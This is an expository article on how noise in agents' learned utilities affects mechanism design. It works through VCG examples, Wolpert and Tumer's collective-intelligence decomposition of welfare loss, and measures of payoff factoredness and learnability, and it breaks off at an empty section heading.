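# Noise in learned agent utility functions and its effect on mechanism design

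## Utilities, welfare and where noise enters

Mechanism design is the part of economics and computer science that deals with writing rules for groups, such as how an auction sets prices, how a network divides bandwidth, or how a firm shares equipment among its departments. The people or programs that act under these rules are called *agents*. Each agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome according to how good it is for that agent. The designer has a welfare function, G, which rates outcomes for the whole group. A mechanism is the rule that turns the agents' reports or actions into an outcome and, often, payments.

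Many real agents have to learn their own utilities, although much of the theory assumes they already know them. An advertiser estimates the value of a slot on a web page from a few weeks of sales, and a scheduling program learns which jobs to accept from past rewards. Such agents act on or report estimates, and estimates from limited data contain noise, meaning variation that does not reflect an option's true effect or value. A mechanism that picks the best outcome from exact reports may pick a worse one from noisy reports. How much worse depends on where the noise comes from and how much of the system the designer controls.

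A computing cluster shared by several teams in one company is a convenient example. Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) use nearly the same one in *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback*, where a provider serves many customers from one set of machines, and chooses a service level for each and charges for it. The customers may be other teams in the provider's organisation. The company may already have a G it cares about, such as the number of jobs finished per day. Otherwise, the designer has to build one from the teams' utilities, for example by taking their sum or the utility of the worst-off team. Tumer and Wolpert point out in *A Survey of Collectives* that maximising one would produce a different system from maximising the other. Auction theory usually uses the sum.

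Even agents who know everything can make choices that are bad for G. Suppose ten teams each have one job to run (the numbers here and below are invented for illustration). A job takes ten hours on the slow part of the cluster. On the fast part, it takes as many hours as there are jobs there. If all ten teams choose the fast part, each waits ten hours, and no team would finish sooner by moving. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each agent has made its best choice given the choices of the others. Together the teams wait 100 hours. If five had chosen the slow part, the total would have been 75. No team is mistaken about anything, so the loss comes from the gap between what is good for a team and what is good for the company, and any noise is in addition to that gap.

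### The VCG rule with three teams

To close such a gap, the cluster's operator needs to know what the teams want, but asking them gives them a reason to exaggerate. A mechanism is truthful if no agent gains by misreporting. The strongest version is truthfulness in dominant strategies, which means an honest report is an agent's best choice whatever the others report.

The best-known mechanism with this property is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after the three economists who developed it. Each agent reports a value for each outcome. The operator picks the outcome with the highest total and charges each agent the loss its presence causes the others. In symbols, let V(ω) be the total reported value of outcome ω, let V₋ᵢ(ω) be the same total without agent i, and let ω* be the outcome that maximises V. Agent i then pays

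pᵢ = max V₋ᵢ(ω) − V₋ᵢ(ω*),

where the maximum runs over all possible outcomes. The totals normally include the operator's own costs, which the example below sets to zero.

Suppose the cluster has two overnight blocks to give away. Team A has a large job that needs both blocks and is worth 10 to the team. Teams B and C need one block each, worth 7 to B and 5 to C. All three report these values honestly.

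| Team | Needs | Value | Gets | Pays | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | both blocks | 10 | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| B | one block | 7 | one block | 5 | 2 |
| C | one block | 5 | one block | 3 | 2 |

Serving B and C yields 12, against 10 for serving A, so B and C get the blocks. Without B, the cluster would run A's job, and the teams other than B would get a total value of 10. With B present, they get only the 5 that goes to C. B's presence therefore reduces the other teams' total value by 5, and B pays that amount. The same calculation for C gives a payment of 10 − 7 = 3. A pays nothing because the other teams would get 12 with or without it.

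Honesty is each agent's best policy here. An agent's net gain, its value minus its payment, is V(ω*) − max V₋ᵢ(ω), with agent i's true value in the first term. For both winners this is 12 − 10 = 2. Agent i's report does not affect the second term, so the agent can do better only by increasing the first term, total welfare, which the operator already maximises when the report is true. If B claims its block is worth 4, A wins and B gains nothing instead of 2. An honest agent also never has a net loss, a property called individual rationality.

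The argument depends on B knowing that its value is 7.

### Four ways to get a report wrong

Suppose team C, whose block is worth 5, reports 2. B and C together now appear to be worth 9, so the operator gives both blocks to A, and true welfare falls from 12 to 10. B and C each lose the 2 they would have gained, even though B made no mistake. A gains 1, because it pays 9 for a job worth 10. A smaller error that keeps C's report above 3 leaves the allocation unchanged but still changes what B pays. If C reports 4, B's payment rises from 5 to 6.

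There are several ways for C to arrive at its 2, and they call for different repairs.

One source of noise is the behaviour of other agents. Last month C tried out a block on a night when A was saturating the teams' shared storage, and C's job ran slowly. The reading was accurate for that night, but it mostly reflected A's decision. Other agents' actions are noise to C even if nothing about them is random. Wolpert and Tumer (1999) use the word in this sense in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*. They observe that when every agent's reward is the performance of the whole system, the effect of any one agent's actions will be "swamped" by the effects of the others as the number of agents grows.

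Suppose 100 programs each run one machine in a cluster, and each program's reward is the cluster's total output. As the programs experiment, each machine's output varies independently from night to night with a standard deviation of one unit. The other 99 machines then add noise with a standard deviation of about ten units to each program's reward. If a program made a change worth one unit, it would need nearly 800 nights with the change and as many without it before the difference was twice its standard error. With 1,000 machines, it would need about 8,000 of each. These figures are optimistic because they assume the other programs' output varies around a fixed average. The others are also learning, so that average shifts while each program is trying to measure the effect of its own change.

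C would face random measurement error even if it had the cluster to itself, because a machine might fail or few customers might visit its website on a given night. Kandasamy and colleagues define an agent's value for an allocation as the mean of the random reward the agent sees when it receives that allocation. If C's nightly reward is normally distributed with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, it will be 2 or less about one night in six. This kind of noise is the easiest to handle because averaging reduces it. The standard deviation of the average is 1 after nine nights and 0.5 after 36.

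Or C's own estimate may be poor in a way that more nights of the same data would not fix. Perhaps C has never run anything on a block and extrapolates from small jobs on a desktop machine, or its records are accurate but date from before its product changed. In such cases the data may be accurate but C draws the wrong conclusion from them. Kandasamy and colleagues call the assumption that agents know their own values "a crucial shortcoming of most mechanism design work", and they expect it to fail especially where agents are unsophisticated or where there are very many possible allocations. A team facing forty service levels has forty values to estimate, most of them for levels it will never use. This takes engineers' time, so a sensible team may well stop before its estimates are good. Poor estimates and measurement error can overlap in practice, as when a team has one bad night and treats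 it as typical, but the distinction matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for more data.

Finally, C may know that its block is worth 5 but report 2 by mistake, because someone entered the value per job on a form that asked for the value per night. C's private plans remain sound, and only the operator works from a wrong number. Other kinds of noise mislead the agent itself.

A truthful mechanism gives C a reason to report what it believes, but it does not make the belief correct or catch a typing error in the report.

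### Noise and lies

C could also report 2 on purpose. Under VCG that would only hurt C, but many real rules are not truthful. Suppose each winner had to pay what it reported. If C reported its true value of 5, it would win its block, pay 5 and gain nothing, whereas a report of 3.5 would still win (7 + 3.5 is more than 10) and leave C with a gain of 1.5. But C does not see the other reports. If it wrongly guessed that A would report only 8, it might report 2, thinking that was enough to win, and lose the block.

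The damage from a lie looks the same to the operator as the damage from noise, but lying depends on the mechanism's rule. If underreporting stops being profitable, a rational liar will stop doing it, while a team with a bad estimate will keep reporting that estimate. Averaging reduces random error but doesn't correct a consistent lie. If a team always underreports its value by 3, the average of ten reports will also be 3 too low.

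An operator often can't tell which of the two it faces, so it doesn't know which remedy to use. In the setting of Kandasamy and colleagues, only the agent sees its reward, and it sends in a report after every round. It can therefore misreport in any round, and may even accept early losses to steer later allocations its way. Kandasamy and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on advertising auctions, where the platform counts the clicks itself, so both sides can see the random part of the reward. A cluster operator is somewhere in between, because its logs show how long C's job ran and whether a machine failed, but not what the finished job was worth to C.

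Watching a team's reports over time gives only limited help in telling noise from lying. Consistently low reports may be lies, but they can also come from a team with a faulty model of its own business, and a careful liar can add scatter to imitate noise. A better test is to change the payment rule and see whether the reports change. Even this is inconclusive when agents are still learning, because their reports would have changed anyway.

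The designer also cannot simply correct for noise first and then rely on VCG to make truthful reporting optimal. Suppose the operator knows that reports are noisy and moves each one halfway towards the average of all teams before running VCG. A team that is confident its value is unusually high now has a reason to overstate it, so that the corrected report matches that value.

### Who sets the utilities

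How much of this a designer has to worry about depends on whether the agents have their own utilities. Tumer and Wolpert distinguish two situations. In the first, the designer assigns each agent's payoff function, as when an engineer decides what each satellite or router should try to maximise. In the second, the agents already have utilities and the designer can only add incentives. This is the usual situation in economics, where the agents are human.

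The cluster has both. The programs that run individual machines have only the utilities someone gives them, and one of the problems Tumer and Wolpert list is how to set the rewards of computing nodes so that together they process the most jobs. Wolpert and Tumer had argued in 1999 that when the designer controls the agents' whole "psychology", mechanisms that elicit honesty, such as auctions, are unnecessary. That seems right as long as the payoff depends on things the agent cannot simply write down for itself, such as jobs completed. The remaining noise comes mostly from other agents' moves and from measurement, and the designer has the unusual option of choosing a different payoff function to reduce it.

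The operator cannot control how much a team values a finished job. For team C, that value depends on its customers and deadlines. Tumer and Wolpert describe this formally. In mechanism design, an agent's utility is a fixed function, and the designer cannot control some of its arguments. The designer controls only the part that maps all agents' bids to goods and money. That part must usually treat all agents alike, so the operator cannot give C a special tariff to suit preferences that do not show up in C's bids. All four kinds of noise can occur in this setting, and teams can also lie.

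The distinction, and much of the vocabulary of signal and noise that goes with it, comes from collective intelligence (COIN), a research programme that David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer ran at NASA's Ames Research Center. Its main publications appeared between 1999 and 2004. Wolpert and Tumer were interested in large systems with little or no central control, such as constellations of satellites or packet routing in a data network. Each agent in these systems runs a reinforcement learning algorithm, which adjusts the agent's behaviour to raise a numerical reward. They wanted to know what rewards to give the agents so that each would raise G by pursuing its own reward.

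They thought that mechanism design was the nearest existing field, but that it fell short because it concentrates on equilibrium. Real agents are not perfectly rational, they objected, so "no real system is at a game-theoretic equilibrium". They had a good argument for why this matters. If the designer may assign any payoff, an analysis of equilibria has a trivial solution, called a team game, in which every agent is paid G itself. Any outcome that maximises G is then an equilibrium. But a team game often does badly in a large system because, as the 800 nights illustrate, the agents cannot see how their own moves affect G. Wolpert (2003), in *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, accounted for this by splitting a system's performance into three terms, which he linked loosely to search, economics and machine learning. The signal-to-noise problem belongs to the machine learning term. Wolpert,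 Tumer and Bandari, in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, describe the framework more modestly, as an extension of mechanism design to behaviour away from equilibrium and to what agents can learn.

The complaint goes too far as a verdict on economics. Economists had studied auctions among bidders unsure of their own values for decades before 1999. They had also studied learning in games, work that Tumer and Wolpert themselves call more relevant to their purposes than traditional game theory, though they object that it generally has no welfare function and analyses existing systems instead of designing new ones. That gap has since narrowed. *Distributed Mechanism Design with Learning Guarantees* (2017) presents mechanisms for dividing private goods and for funding public ones. The designer can tune their free parameters so that each round of adjustment brings the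 agents closer to the equilibrium, which guarantees convergence for a class of learning rules.

A narrower version of the complaint is more defensible. Economists could seldom choose an agent's entire payoff, so they had little reason to ask which of several payoffs, all equally aligned with welfare, would be easiest for an agent to learn from.

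## Splitting a welfare loss into three causes

A designer who can choose an agent's payoff has to find out what is wrong with the current one. Suppose the shared cluster finishes 940 jobs a night when 1,000 are possible. The programs that run the machines may be choosing badly even by their own payoffs, because they cannot detect the effects of their actions. They may be choosing well, but by payoffs that conflict with G. Or each program may already be doing the best thing for the cluster, given what the others do, so that only a joint change would help. A mistaken diagnosis can increase the loss, because cleaner rewards help with the first problem but make programs with conflicting payoffs better at doing harm.

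Wolpert separates these possibilities with a three-term split that he calls the central equation. It relies on a way of scoring moves that works for any utility function.

### The intelligence of a move

Hold the other agents' moves fixed and list every move the agent could have made, including the one it did make. The intelligence of its move, for a given utility, is the share of that list that scores no better than the actual move. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, write this for agent i, utility U and joint move z as

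N(z) = ∫ dμ(z′) Θ[U(z) − U(z′)].

Here z′ runs over the joint moves that differ from z only in agent i's part, μ gives each a weight (the weights add up to 1), and Θ equals 1 when its argument is zero or positive and 0 otherwise. If the list of moves is short and the weights are equal, the formula gives the fraction of those moves for which Θ equals 1.

Suppose one program can take its jobs from any of five queues.

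| Queue | Jobs this machine finishes | Jobs the cluster finishes (G) | Intelligence for own output | Intelligence for G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 940 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 10 | 955 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 9 | 962 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 7 | 958 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 4 | 950 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

If the program's payoff is its own machine's output, queue 1 maximizes that payoff but is the worst choice for G, perhaps because its jobs read so much from the shared storage that they slow every other machine in the cluster. A program that picked queue 3 by mistake would therefore produce a higher G than one that correctly maximized its payoff.

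Since intelligence is a rank, it doesn't measure how much better one move is than another. The cluster loses 4 jobs in a move from queue 3 to queue 4 and 10 in a move from queue 5 to queue 1, yet both lower the score by 0.2. The score also depends on which moves are listed. If the operator added five useless queues, the intelligence of choosing queue 5, measured by the machine's own output, would rise from 0.2 to 0.6 without any change in behaviour. Wolpert concedes that the choice of weights is arbitrary, and he allows other scores, as long as they run from 0 to 1 and depend only on how the utility ranks the agent's moves.

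The name "intelligence" can mislead, because a lucky guess scores as high as a clever choice. A program choosing among the five queues at random would average 0.6. Wolpert proves that when a move is chosen at random from a continuous range without ties, intelligence is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 whatever the utility, so it averages 0.5.

### Deriving the equation

Each run of the system produces one intelligence per agent for the agents' own payoffs, and one per agent for welfare. Call these two lists N_g and N_G, and let s stand for everything the designer chooses, including the payoffs. The probability of a given level of welfare is its probability under each possible N_G, weighted by how likely that N_G is:

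P(G | s) = ∫ dN_G P(G | N_G, s) P(N_G | s).

The same step splits the last factor according to N_g:

P(N_G | s) = ∫ dN_g P(N_G | N_g, s) P(N_g | s).

Putting the second line into the first gives the central equation:

P(G | s) = ∫ dN_G P(G | N_G, s) ∫ dN_g P(N_G | N_g, s) P(N_g | s).

Both lines follow from the ordinary rule for averaging over cases, which requires no assumptions about the agents, so the result holds for any system.

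The factor on the right, P(N_g | s), is the learning term, which is good when agents usually find moves that score well on their own payoffs. The 100 programs rewarded with the cluster's total output had a bad learning term. Better software would not necessarily help because, as Wolpert points out, even an agent that makes perfect use of its data can end up with low intelligence. Such an agent picks the move with the highest expected payoff over everything the others might be doing, but the move's intelligence depends on what they actually did. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer prove an upper limit on expected intelligence that falls as a payoff becomes more sensitive to other agents' moves relative to the agent's own. Low sensitivity to the others is therefore necessary for good moves but not sufficient, though Wolpert and Tumer report that the limit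 is usually tight in practice.

The middle term, P(N_G | N_g, s), measures alignment, and it is good when moves that raise an agent's payoff also raise welfare. It was poor for the ten teams that all crowded onto the fast part of the cluster. At their Nash equilibrium, each team had intelligence 1 for its own waiting time but only 0.5 for total waiting time, because any one team's move to the slow part would have cut the total from 100 hours to 91. When a payoff is factored, the two scores are always equal, so the alignment term is perfect.

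P(G | N_G, s) is the search term. Suppose two programs must exchange files, and the cluster finishes 1,000 jobs if both use a new format, 940 if both use the old one and 900 if they differ. If both now use the old one, either program would lower G by switching alone. Each therefore has intelligence 1 for G, but the cluster is at a local maximum, 60 jobs short of its best. Physicists call this frustration in spin glasses, which are models of magnets in which each atom's neighbours pull it in conflicting directions. Wolpert translates frustration as a state where every agent's intelligence is 1 and the system is still not at its best point.

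Noise in one agent's report can move from the learning term to another agent's alignment term. In the VCG example, where team C's block was worth 5, let C's possible reports be the whole numbers from 0 to 10, with ties going to A. If C reports 2 by mistake, its report has an intelligence of 4/11 for both C's net gain and welfare. C's payoff is aligned with welfare, so the loss comes entirely from the learning term. Now suppose C correctly reports 5, but A reports 13 for a job worth 10. C could win only by reporting 7 or more and paying 6 for a block worth 5, so its honest report has an intelligence of 1 for its net gain. For true welfare, the same report has an intelligence of only 7/11, because a winning report would have raised the total from 10 to 12. VCG aligns each team with *reported* welfare, so A's error becomes an alignment problem for C.

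### A version with two levels

The arithmetic is easiest to see if each quantity is either high or low. All figures in this example are invented. Suppose G is high with probability 0.7 when N_G is high and with probability 0.1 when N_G is low. The operator is comparing three payoffs.

The team payoff, G itself, is perfectly aligned, but the programs find good moves only 30% of the time. A selfish payoff gives each program its own output. With this payoff, programs find good moves 90% of the time, but N_G is high in only 40% of the cases where they choose well and 30% of the cases where they choose badly. A difference payoff subtracts from G a term that the program cannot influence, which removes much of the noise and keeps the alignment perfect. With this payoff, programs find good moves 80% of the time.

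For the selfish payoff, N_G is high with probability 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.39, so G is high with probability 0.39 × 0.7 + 0.61 × 0.1 = 0.334. The same method gives the others.

| Payoff | P(N_g high) | P(N_G high) | P(G high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.280 |
| Selfish | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.334 |
| Difference | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.580 |

The selfish payoff leads to better results for the cluster than the team payoff, even though it often rewards actions that hurt the cluster. Programs that reliably pursue a bad proxy can do more for the cluster than programs that pursue the right goal but can't detect which actions advance it. The ranking would reverse if the team payoff's figure rose from 30% to above 39%, which might happen in a smaller cluster.

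We can use the same numbers to decide which repair is worth making. The next table gives the increase in P(G high) from making one term perfect or, for search, from raising the 0.7 to 0.9.

| Payoff | Perfect learning | Perfect alignment | Better search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | +0.420 | 0 | +0.060 |
| Selfish | +0.006 | +0.306 | +0.078 |
| Difference | +0.120 | 0 | +0.160 |

An operator with selfish programs who spent a year improving their learning algorithms would gain less than one percentage point.

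Better search helps most under the difference payoff, because the programs reach a high N_G more often. The terms multiply, so a loss doesn't divide into three parts that add up. Under the team payoff, raising the 0.7 to 1 would add 0.09 if the operator did it before any other repair, but 0.30 if learning were already perfect, so there is no single correct answer to how much of the original loss was due to poor search.

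Reducing a list of intelligences to "high" or "low" also hides how many agents are choosing well. If each of 100 programs independently has a 95% chance of making a good move, all of them do so at once in only 0.6% of runs. For a large system, "high" therefore has to mean that most agents are choosing well.

### An experiment that varies the terms

Wolpert and colleagues ran a comparison that comes close to switching the terms on and off. The task was bin packing, with 20 items to fit into as few bins of fixed capacity as possible. Each agent chose the bin for one item. Some versions used a team payoff and others a difference payoff. Some added simulated annealing, a search method that tries random changes, keeps the improvements and occasionally accepts a worse arrangement in order to escape a local maximum. Annealing also ran by itself, without learning agents. These are the results after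 200 steps, where fewer bins are better:

| Method | Terms addressed | Average bins | Runs within one bin of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference payoff with annealing | all | 3.32 ± 0.22 | 72% |
| Difference payoff | learning, alignment | 3.52 ± 0.20 | 64% |
| Annealing only | search | 6.00 ± 0.19 | 0% |
| Team payoff | alignment | 7.84 ± 0.15 | 0% |
| Team payoff with annealing | alignment, search | 7.84 ± 0.17 | 0% |

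Wolpert and colleagues conclude that the method addressing all three terms did best and that those addressing a single term did worst. The table only partly supports this. The team payoff with annealing addresses two terms but still shares last place, behind annealing alone. They attribute this to annealing having had more tuning. Another possible reason, based on the multiplication above, is that better search adds little while agents cannot learn. But then search should have helped noticeably once the difference payoff let agents learn, and the gap between 3.52 and 3.32 is no larger than the stated errors. The experiment does clearly show the value of a payoff that agents can learn from.

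Wolpert and Tumer found the same weakness in the team payoff in a game where players choose which nights to visit a bar that is dull when empty and unpleasant when crowded. Paying every player the total enjoyment worked adequately with few players and got worse as the number of players grew, even though the payoff stayed perfectly aligned.

### What the identity leaves open

The central equation is true of every system, so it predicts nothing by itself. Wolpert acknowledges in a footnote that the utility used to calculate N_g is "just an expansion variable". The equation would still hold if an operator scored the programs on the alphabetical order of their queues' names, but the learning and alignment terms would be useless for deciding what to change. Those terms become informative when N_g is calculated from the payoff the agents are actually pursuing, which has to be established empirically.

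Diagnosing a loss with the equation also requires more data than a system normally records. A nightly log contains only the G that occurred. To find N_G for 100 programs that each choose one of five queues, the operator needs the G that would have occurred under 400 other choices, four for each program. Getting those values requires a simulator or a long series of experiments.

Another difficulty is that s appears in every factor. The two-level example kept the 0.7 and 0.1 fixed when the payoff changed, which made the comparison easy, but they may not stay fixed in a real system. Programs with clear payoffs might settle quickly into the nearest arrangement, while those with noisy payoffs keep changing their moves and occasionally find a better one. In the example, the difference payoff's 0.7 would have to fall to about 0.39 before the selfish payoff caught up. Wolpert notes that the balance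 between trying new moves and repeating good ones arises inside the agents' learning algorithms as well as in any central search procedure, so the learning and search terms cannot be fully separate. Tumer and Wolpert say that learning and alignment typically conflict too, because a utility that accounts for whether an agent's action is at cross-purposes with the others' is complex and therefore hard to optimise.

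Perfect learning and perfect alignment guarantee only that agents reach a point where no single agent can improve G by itself, like the two programs stuck with the old file format. Later research on the design of agents' payoffs has measured how bad such points can be. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018) uses the price of anarchy, the ratio of welfare at the worst Nash equilibrium to the best possible welfare, and derives exact values for several classes of problem, including covering problems, in which agents choose what to cover and gain little by duplicating each other. According to *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (2025), earlier researchers found payoffs for set covering games with a price of anarchy of 1 − 1/e, which means that every equilibrium achieves at least 63% of the best possible welfare.

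Such a guarantee assumes that every agent moves perfectly and bounds all the welfare loss that remains, so it covers alignment and search together. This can be an advantage, because improving one sometimes worsens the other. *Multiagent Maximum Coverage Problems* (2017) presents a trade-off between the price of anarchy and the price of stability, which is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. Under a factored payoff, the best arrangement is always an equilibrium, because no agent can improve on it. A designer who gives up some welfare at the best equilibrium to improve the worst one must therefore give up perfect alignment. Anyone who graded the alignment term separately would count this as a defect. The paper also describes a way around the trade-off when agents receive one more piece of information about the whole system.

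Wolpert also mentions a two-term variant, which ranks an outcome against all possible outcomes instead of against each agent's own alternatives. The search term then drops out, and the equation reduces to P(G | s) = ∫ dN_g P(G | N_g, s) P(N_g | s).

### From the identity to advice

To recommend one payoff over another, a designer has to predict how the learning term will change. Wolpert observes that no rule can do this for every conceivable learning algorithm. This follows from the "no free lunch" theorems he helped prove, which show that no algorithm beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. The designer therefore has to assume something about the agents, and Wolpert tries to make the weakest assumption that is sufficient, which he calls the first premise.

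Let n be all the information an agent uses to choose its move, and let a utility U, such as welfare, determine which of two moves is better. For each move, a payoff is drawn at random from the outcomes that n leaves possible, with a fresh draw of what the other agents are doing. A positive difference between the better move's payoff and the worse move's favors the better move. Wolpert's *ambiguity*, A(y), is the probability that this difference is at most y, so lower values of A mean that the better move stands out more.

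The first premise compares two states of information, nᵃ and nᵇ. If the ambiguity curve is lower under nᵃ for every pair of moves, the agent will choose better moves under nᵃ, in the sense that

P(U ≤ u | nᵃ) ≤ P(U ≤ u | nᵇ) for every u.

A theorem, which needs no assumption about learning, then turns this into higher expected intelligence.

In the cluster of 100 programs, one move is better than another by one unit of output. Under the team payoff, each draw has a standard deviation of 10, and the worse move comes out ahead 47% of the time. Under a payoff containing only the program's own machine, the standard deviation is 1, and the worse move comes out ahead 24% of the time. The premise doesn't yet hold, because it requires one gap's curve to be lower throughout. The two gaps have the same average but different spreads, so their curves cross. If the operator multiplies the cleaner payoff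 by ten, both gaps have the same spread, but the cleaner one averages 10 units instead of 1, so its curve is lower everywhere.

This explains why the COIN papers claim better results from a more learnable payoff only when it is "appropriately scaled". Scale matters because many learning algorithms explore more when payoffs look similar. Wolpert warns that subtracting a term from G without rescaling can make performance substantially worse.

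Two further premises connect this to the design of a payoff. The second is an approximation that lets the designer analyse the agent as though its information included the payoff it has been given. The third is needed because a new payoff changes the agent's behaviour, which changes the data the agent later learns from. Wolpert assumes that a payoff which separates moves better on the old data will do at least as well on data generated under that payoff. He presents this as typical but does not prove it.

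He defends the first premise by saying it applies to any algorithm "not horribly mis-suited to the learning problem at hand". This is nearly circular, because one could always call an algorithm mis-suited if a clearer payoff made it do worse. Suppose a program keeps any queue that gives a reward above 900 and otherwise tries another. This rule is sensible when the reward is the cluster's total of about 950. But if the operator replaces that reward with the machine's own contribution, about 10 jobs, the program will never settle on a queue, however clearly the new payoff distinguishes the queues.

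The premise may also not apply to a program with a good simulator. It is that a payoff should be judged by separate draws for each move, because most agents never see two moves tried against the same behaviour by everyone else. A good simulator makes that comparison possible. In the example above, the noise from the other 99 machines would then cancel, and the team payoff would be as clear as the cleaner payoff.

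More often, the premise doesn't rank the two payoffs, because it requires one to be better on every pair of moves. A payoff that makes some choices easier to tell apart and others harder does not qualify. Wolpert's main results also assume that changing the payoff mostly shifts and stretches the distributions the agent sees without altering their shape. He says that where this assumption fails badly, even the difference payoff with the highest learnability can do worse than giving every agent G as its payoff.

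## Measuring alignment and signal-to-noise

An operator can compare payoffs that Wolpert's premises do not rank by trying a sample of moves and recording how each payoff and G change. From the results, the operator can calculate the *degree of factoredness*, which measures alignment, and *learnability*, which measures how clearly an agent's own effect stands out in its payoff. Neither measure requires a model of how the agents learn.

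### The procedure

To audit program i in the cluster, the operator would do the following:

1. Choose a queue at random for every program, run the cluster, and record G and program i's payoff.
2. Move program i to another queue chosen at random, leave the other programs where they were, and record both numbers again.
3. Put program i back, choose new queues for all the others, and record program i's payoff.
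4. Repeat several hundred times, with a new starting arrangement each time.

Comparing steps 1 and 2 gives the degree of factoredness. Measuring learnability also requires step 3. Four hundred repetitions take 1,200 runs, or more than three years at one run a night, so most operators would need a simulator.

The operator could save work by auditing a different program each time and reporting the average for the cluster, but the average could hide a few badly misaligned programs. If 97 programs were perfectly aligned and three always worked against G, it would still be 0.97.

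### Degree of factoredness

The definition of a factored payoff allows no exceptions. A payoff that conflicts with welfare on one move in a million fails it, as does one that conflicts half the time. Wolpert therefore suggests several ways to measure partial alignment. One is the probability that a random change in the agent's move changes its payoff and welfare in the same direction:

Fᵢ = P( [gᵢ(z) − gᵢ(z′)] × [G(z) − G(z′)] > 0 ).

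Here gᵢ is agent i's payoff, and z and z′ are joint moves that differ only in agent i's part. The product is positive when both quantities rise or both fall. In *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains*, Agogino and Tumer (2005) calculate alignment separately at each joint move z, as the share of alternatives z′ for which the product is positive.

In the earlier example of five queues, a payoff equal to the machine's own output ranks four of the ten pairs of queues in the same order as G, so F is 0.4. A payoff unrelated to G would average 0.5, and Agogino and Tumer call anything lower anti-factored. F also depends on where the program starts. It is 0 from queue 1, where every switch lowers the machine's output and raises G, and 0.75 from queue 5.

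Wolpert's other suggestions use the intelligence scores. One is 1 minus the average squared gap between an agent's intelligence for G and its intelligence for its own payoff. For the five queues, this is 0.79 if the program chooses at random. Another is the average gap, which is 0 for a factored (perfectly aligned) payoff and positive when moves score better on welfare than on the payoff. Under random choice, the average gap for the five queues is also 0, because both scores average 0.6. If the program settled on queue 1, it would be −0.8. The average gap therefore describes the moves an agent actually makes, and an operator who calculates it from random moves will learn nothing about alignment.

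The score also needs a rule for ties. If program i switches between two idle queues and nothing changes, the product is zero, so even the team payoff would score below 1. Wolpert proves that a payoff is factored exactly when its changes always have the same sign as the changes in G, counting zero as its own sign. This suggests counting a switch as an agreement if it changes neither the payoff nor G, and as a disagreement if it changes only one of them. The operator should also report the number of ties, because a payoff could otherwise score high from switches that change neither.

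### Learnability and opacity

Learnability compares two averages. The numerator is the average change in an agent's payoff when only its own move changes, and the denominator is the average change when only the other agents' moves change. Kim, Chowdhary and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Successor Features for Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

λᵢ(z) = E|gᵢ(z) − gᵢ(zᵢ′, z₋ᵢ)| / E|gᵢ(z) − gᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ′)|,

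where zᵢ′ is a new move for agent i and z₋ᵢ′ is a new set of moves for everyone else. For the 100 programs that share the cluster's total output as their payoff, the ratio is about 0.1. It is infinite for a payoff that depends only on the agent's own move, because the denominator is zero.

Agogino and Tumer instead take the ratio for each sampled pair of joint moves and then average the ratios. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose the agent's own move changes its payoff by 1 in each of three samples, while the others' moves change it by 10, 10 and 0.1. The ratio of the averages is 0.15, but the average of the ratios is 3.4, almost all of it from the one sample in which the others' moves made little difference. The ratio of averages is preferable for an operator because a single such sample affects it less. Figures from papers that use different versions are not comparable.

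Tumer and Wolpert's 2003 version of learnability, Λ, is easier to relate to the amount of data an agent needs. It is the difference between the expected payoffs of two moves, divided by the square root of the payoff's average variance. If the variance is that of a single night's payoff and the nights are independent, an agent needs about 8/Λ² nights with each move before the difference is twice its standard error. A Λ of 0.1 gives the 800 nights calculated earlier for the team payoff.

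In 2001, Wolpert and Tumer had used the ratio the other way up and called it *opacity*:

Ωᵢ(z) = average over z′ of |U(z) − U(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ′)| / |U(z) − U(zᵢ′, z₋ᵢ)|.

The average weights each alternative z′ by a probability derived from how the system behaves. Low opacity means the utility U responds mostly to the agent's own move. The upper limit on expected intelligence described earlier is close to 1 only when expected opacity is low, provided both use the same weights for the agent's moves. An agent can still fall well short of the limit. For example, a program that never tries a second queue won't find the best one, however clear its payoff is. Opacity is also awkward to estimate from samples, because a single switch between two idle queues puts a zero in the denominator.

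None of these ratios predicts learning speed by itself. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, define learnability by the payoff's response to very small changes in the agents' moves. For the bar game, they estimate that a difference payoff is about 11 times as learnable as the team payoff. Players reached the best attendance pattern 5 times as fast with the difference payoff as with the team payoff when only one night counted, and more than 30 times as fast when all seven did. A payoff's scale can also affect learning, but multiplying a payoff by ten leaves its learnability unchanged.

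### Why a payoff can't usually be perfect on both

Tumer and Wolpert state that, in general, a system cannot be factored and also have infinite learnability for all its agents. By definition, a payoff with infinite learnability depends only on the agent's own move, so it always ranks that agent's moves in the same order. A factored payoff must rank them in the same order as G. A payoff can have both properties only if G's ranking of the agent's moves stays the same whatever the other agents do.

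The two programs that exchange files do not meet this condition. Switching one program from the old format to the new raises G from 900 to 1,000 if the other uses the new format, but lowers G from 940 to 900 if the other uses the old one. If a program's payoff depends only on its own format, the switch has the same effect on that payoff in both cases, so the payoff fails to move in the same direction as G in at least one.

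The exception is a system whose parts don't interact. If no machine affected any other, G would be the sum of the machines' outputs, and using each program's own output as its reward would be perfect on both measures. Kim and colleagues make a similar point about value decomposition networks, a method that represents a team's expected reward as a sum of individual values. In theory, the method has infinite learnability, but only if the team's value is such a sum.

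Agogino and Tumer say that highly factored rewards generally have low learnability, and vice versa. This is only a tendency, since replacing the team payoff with a difference payoff usually improves learnability without reducing alignment.

### Sampling error and misread changes

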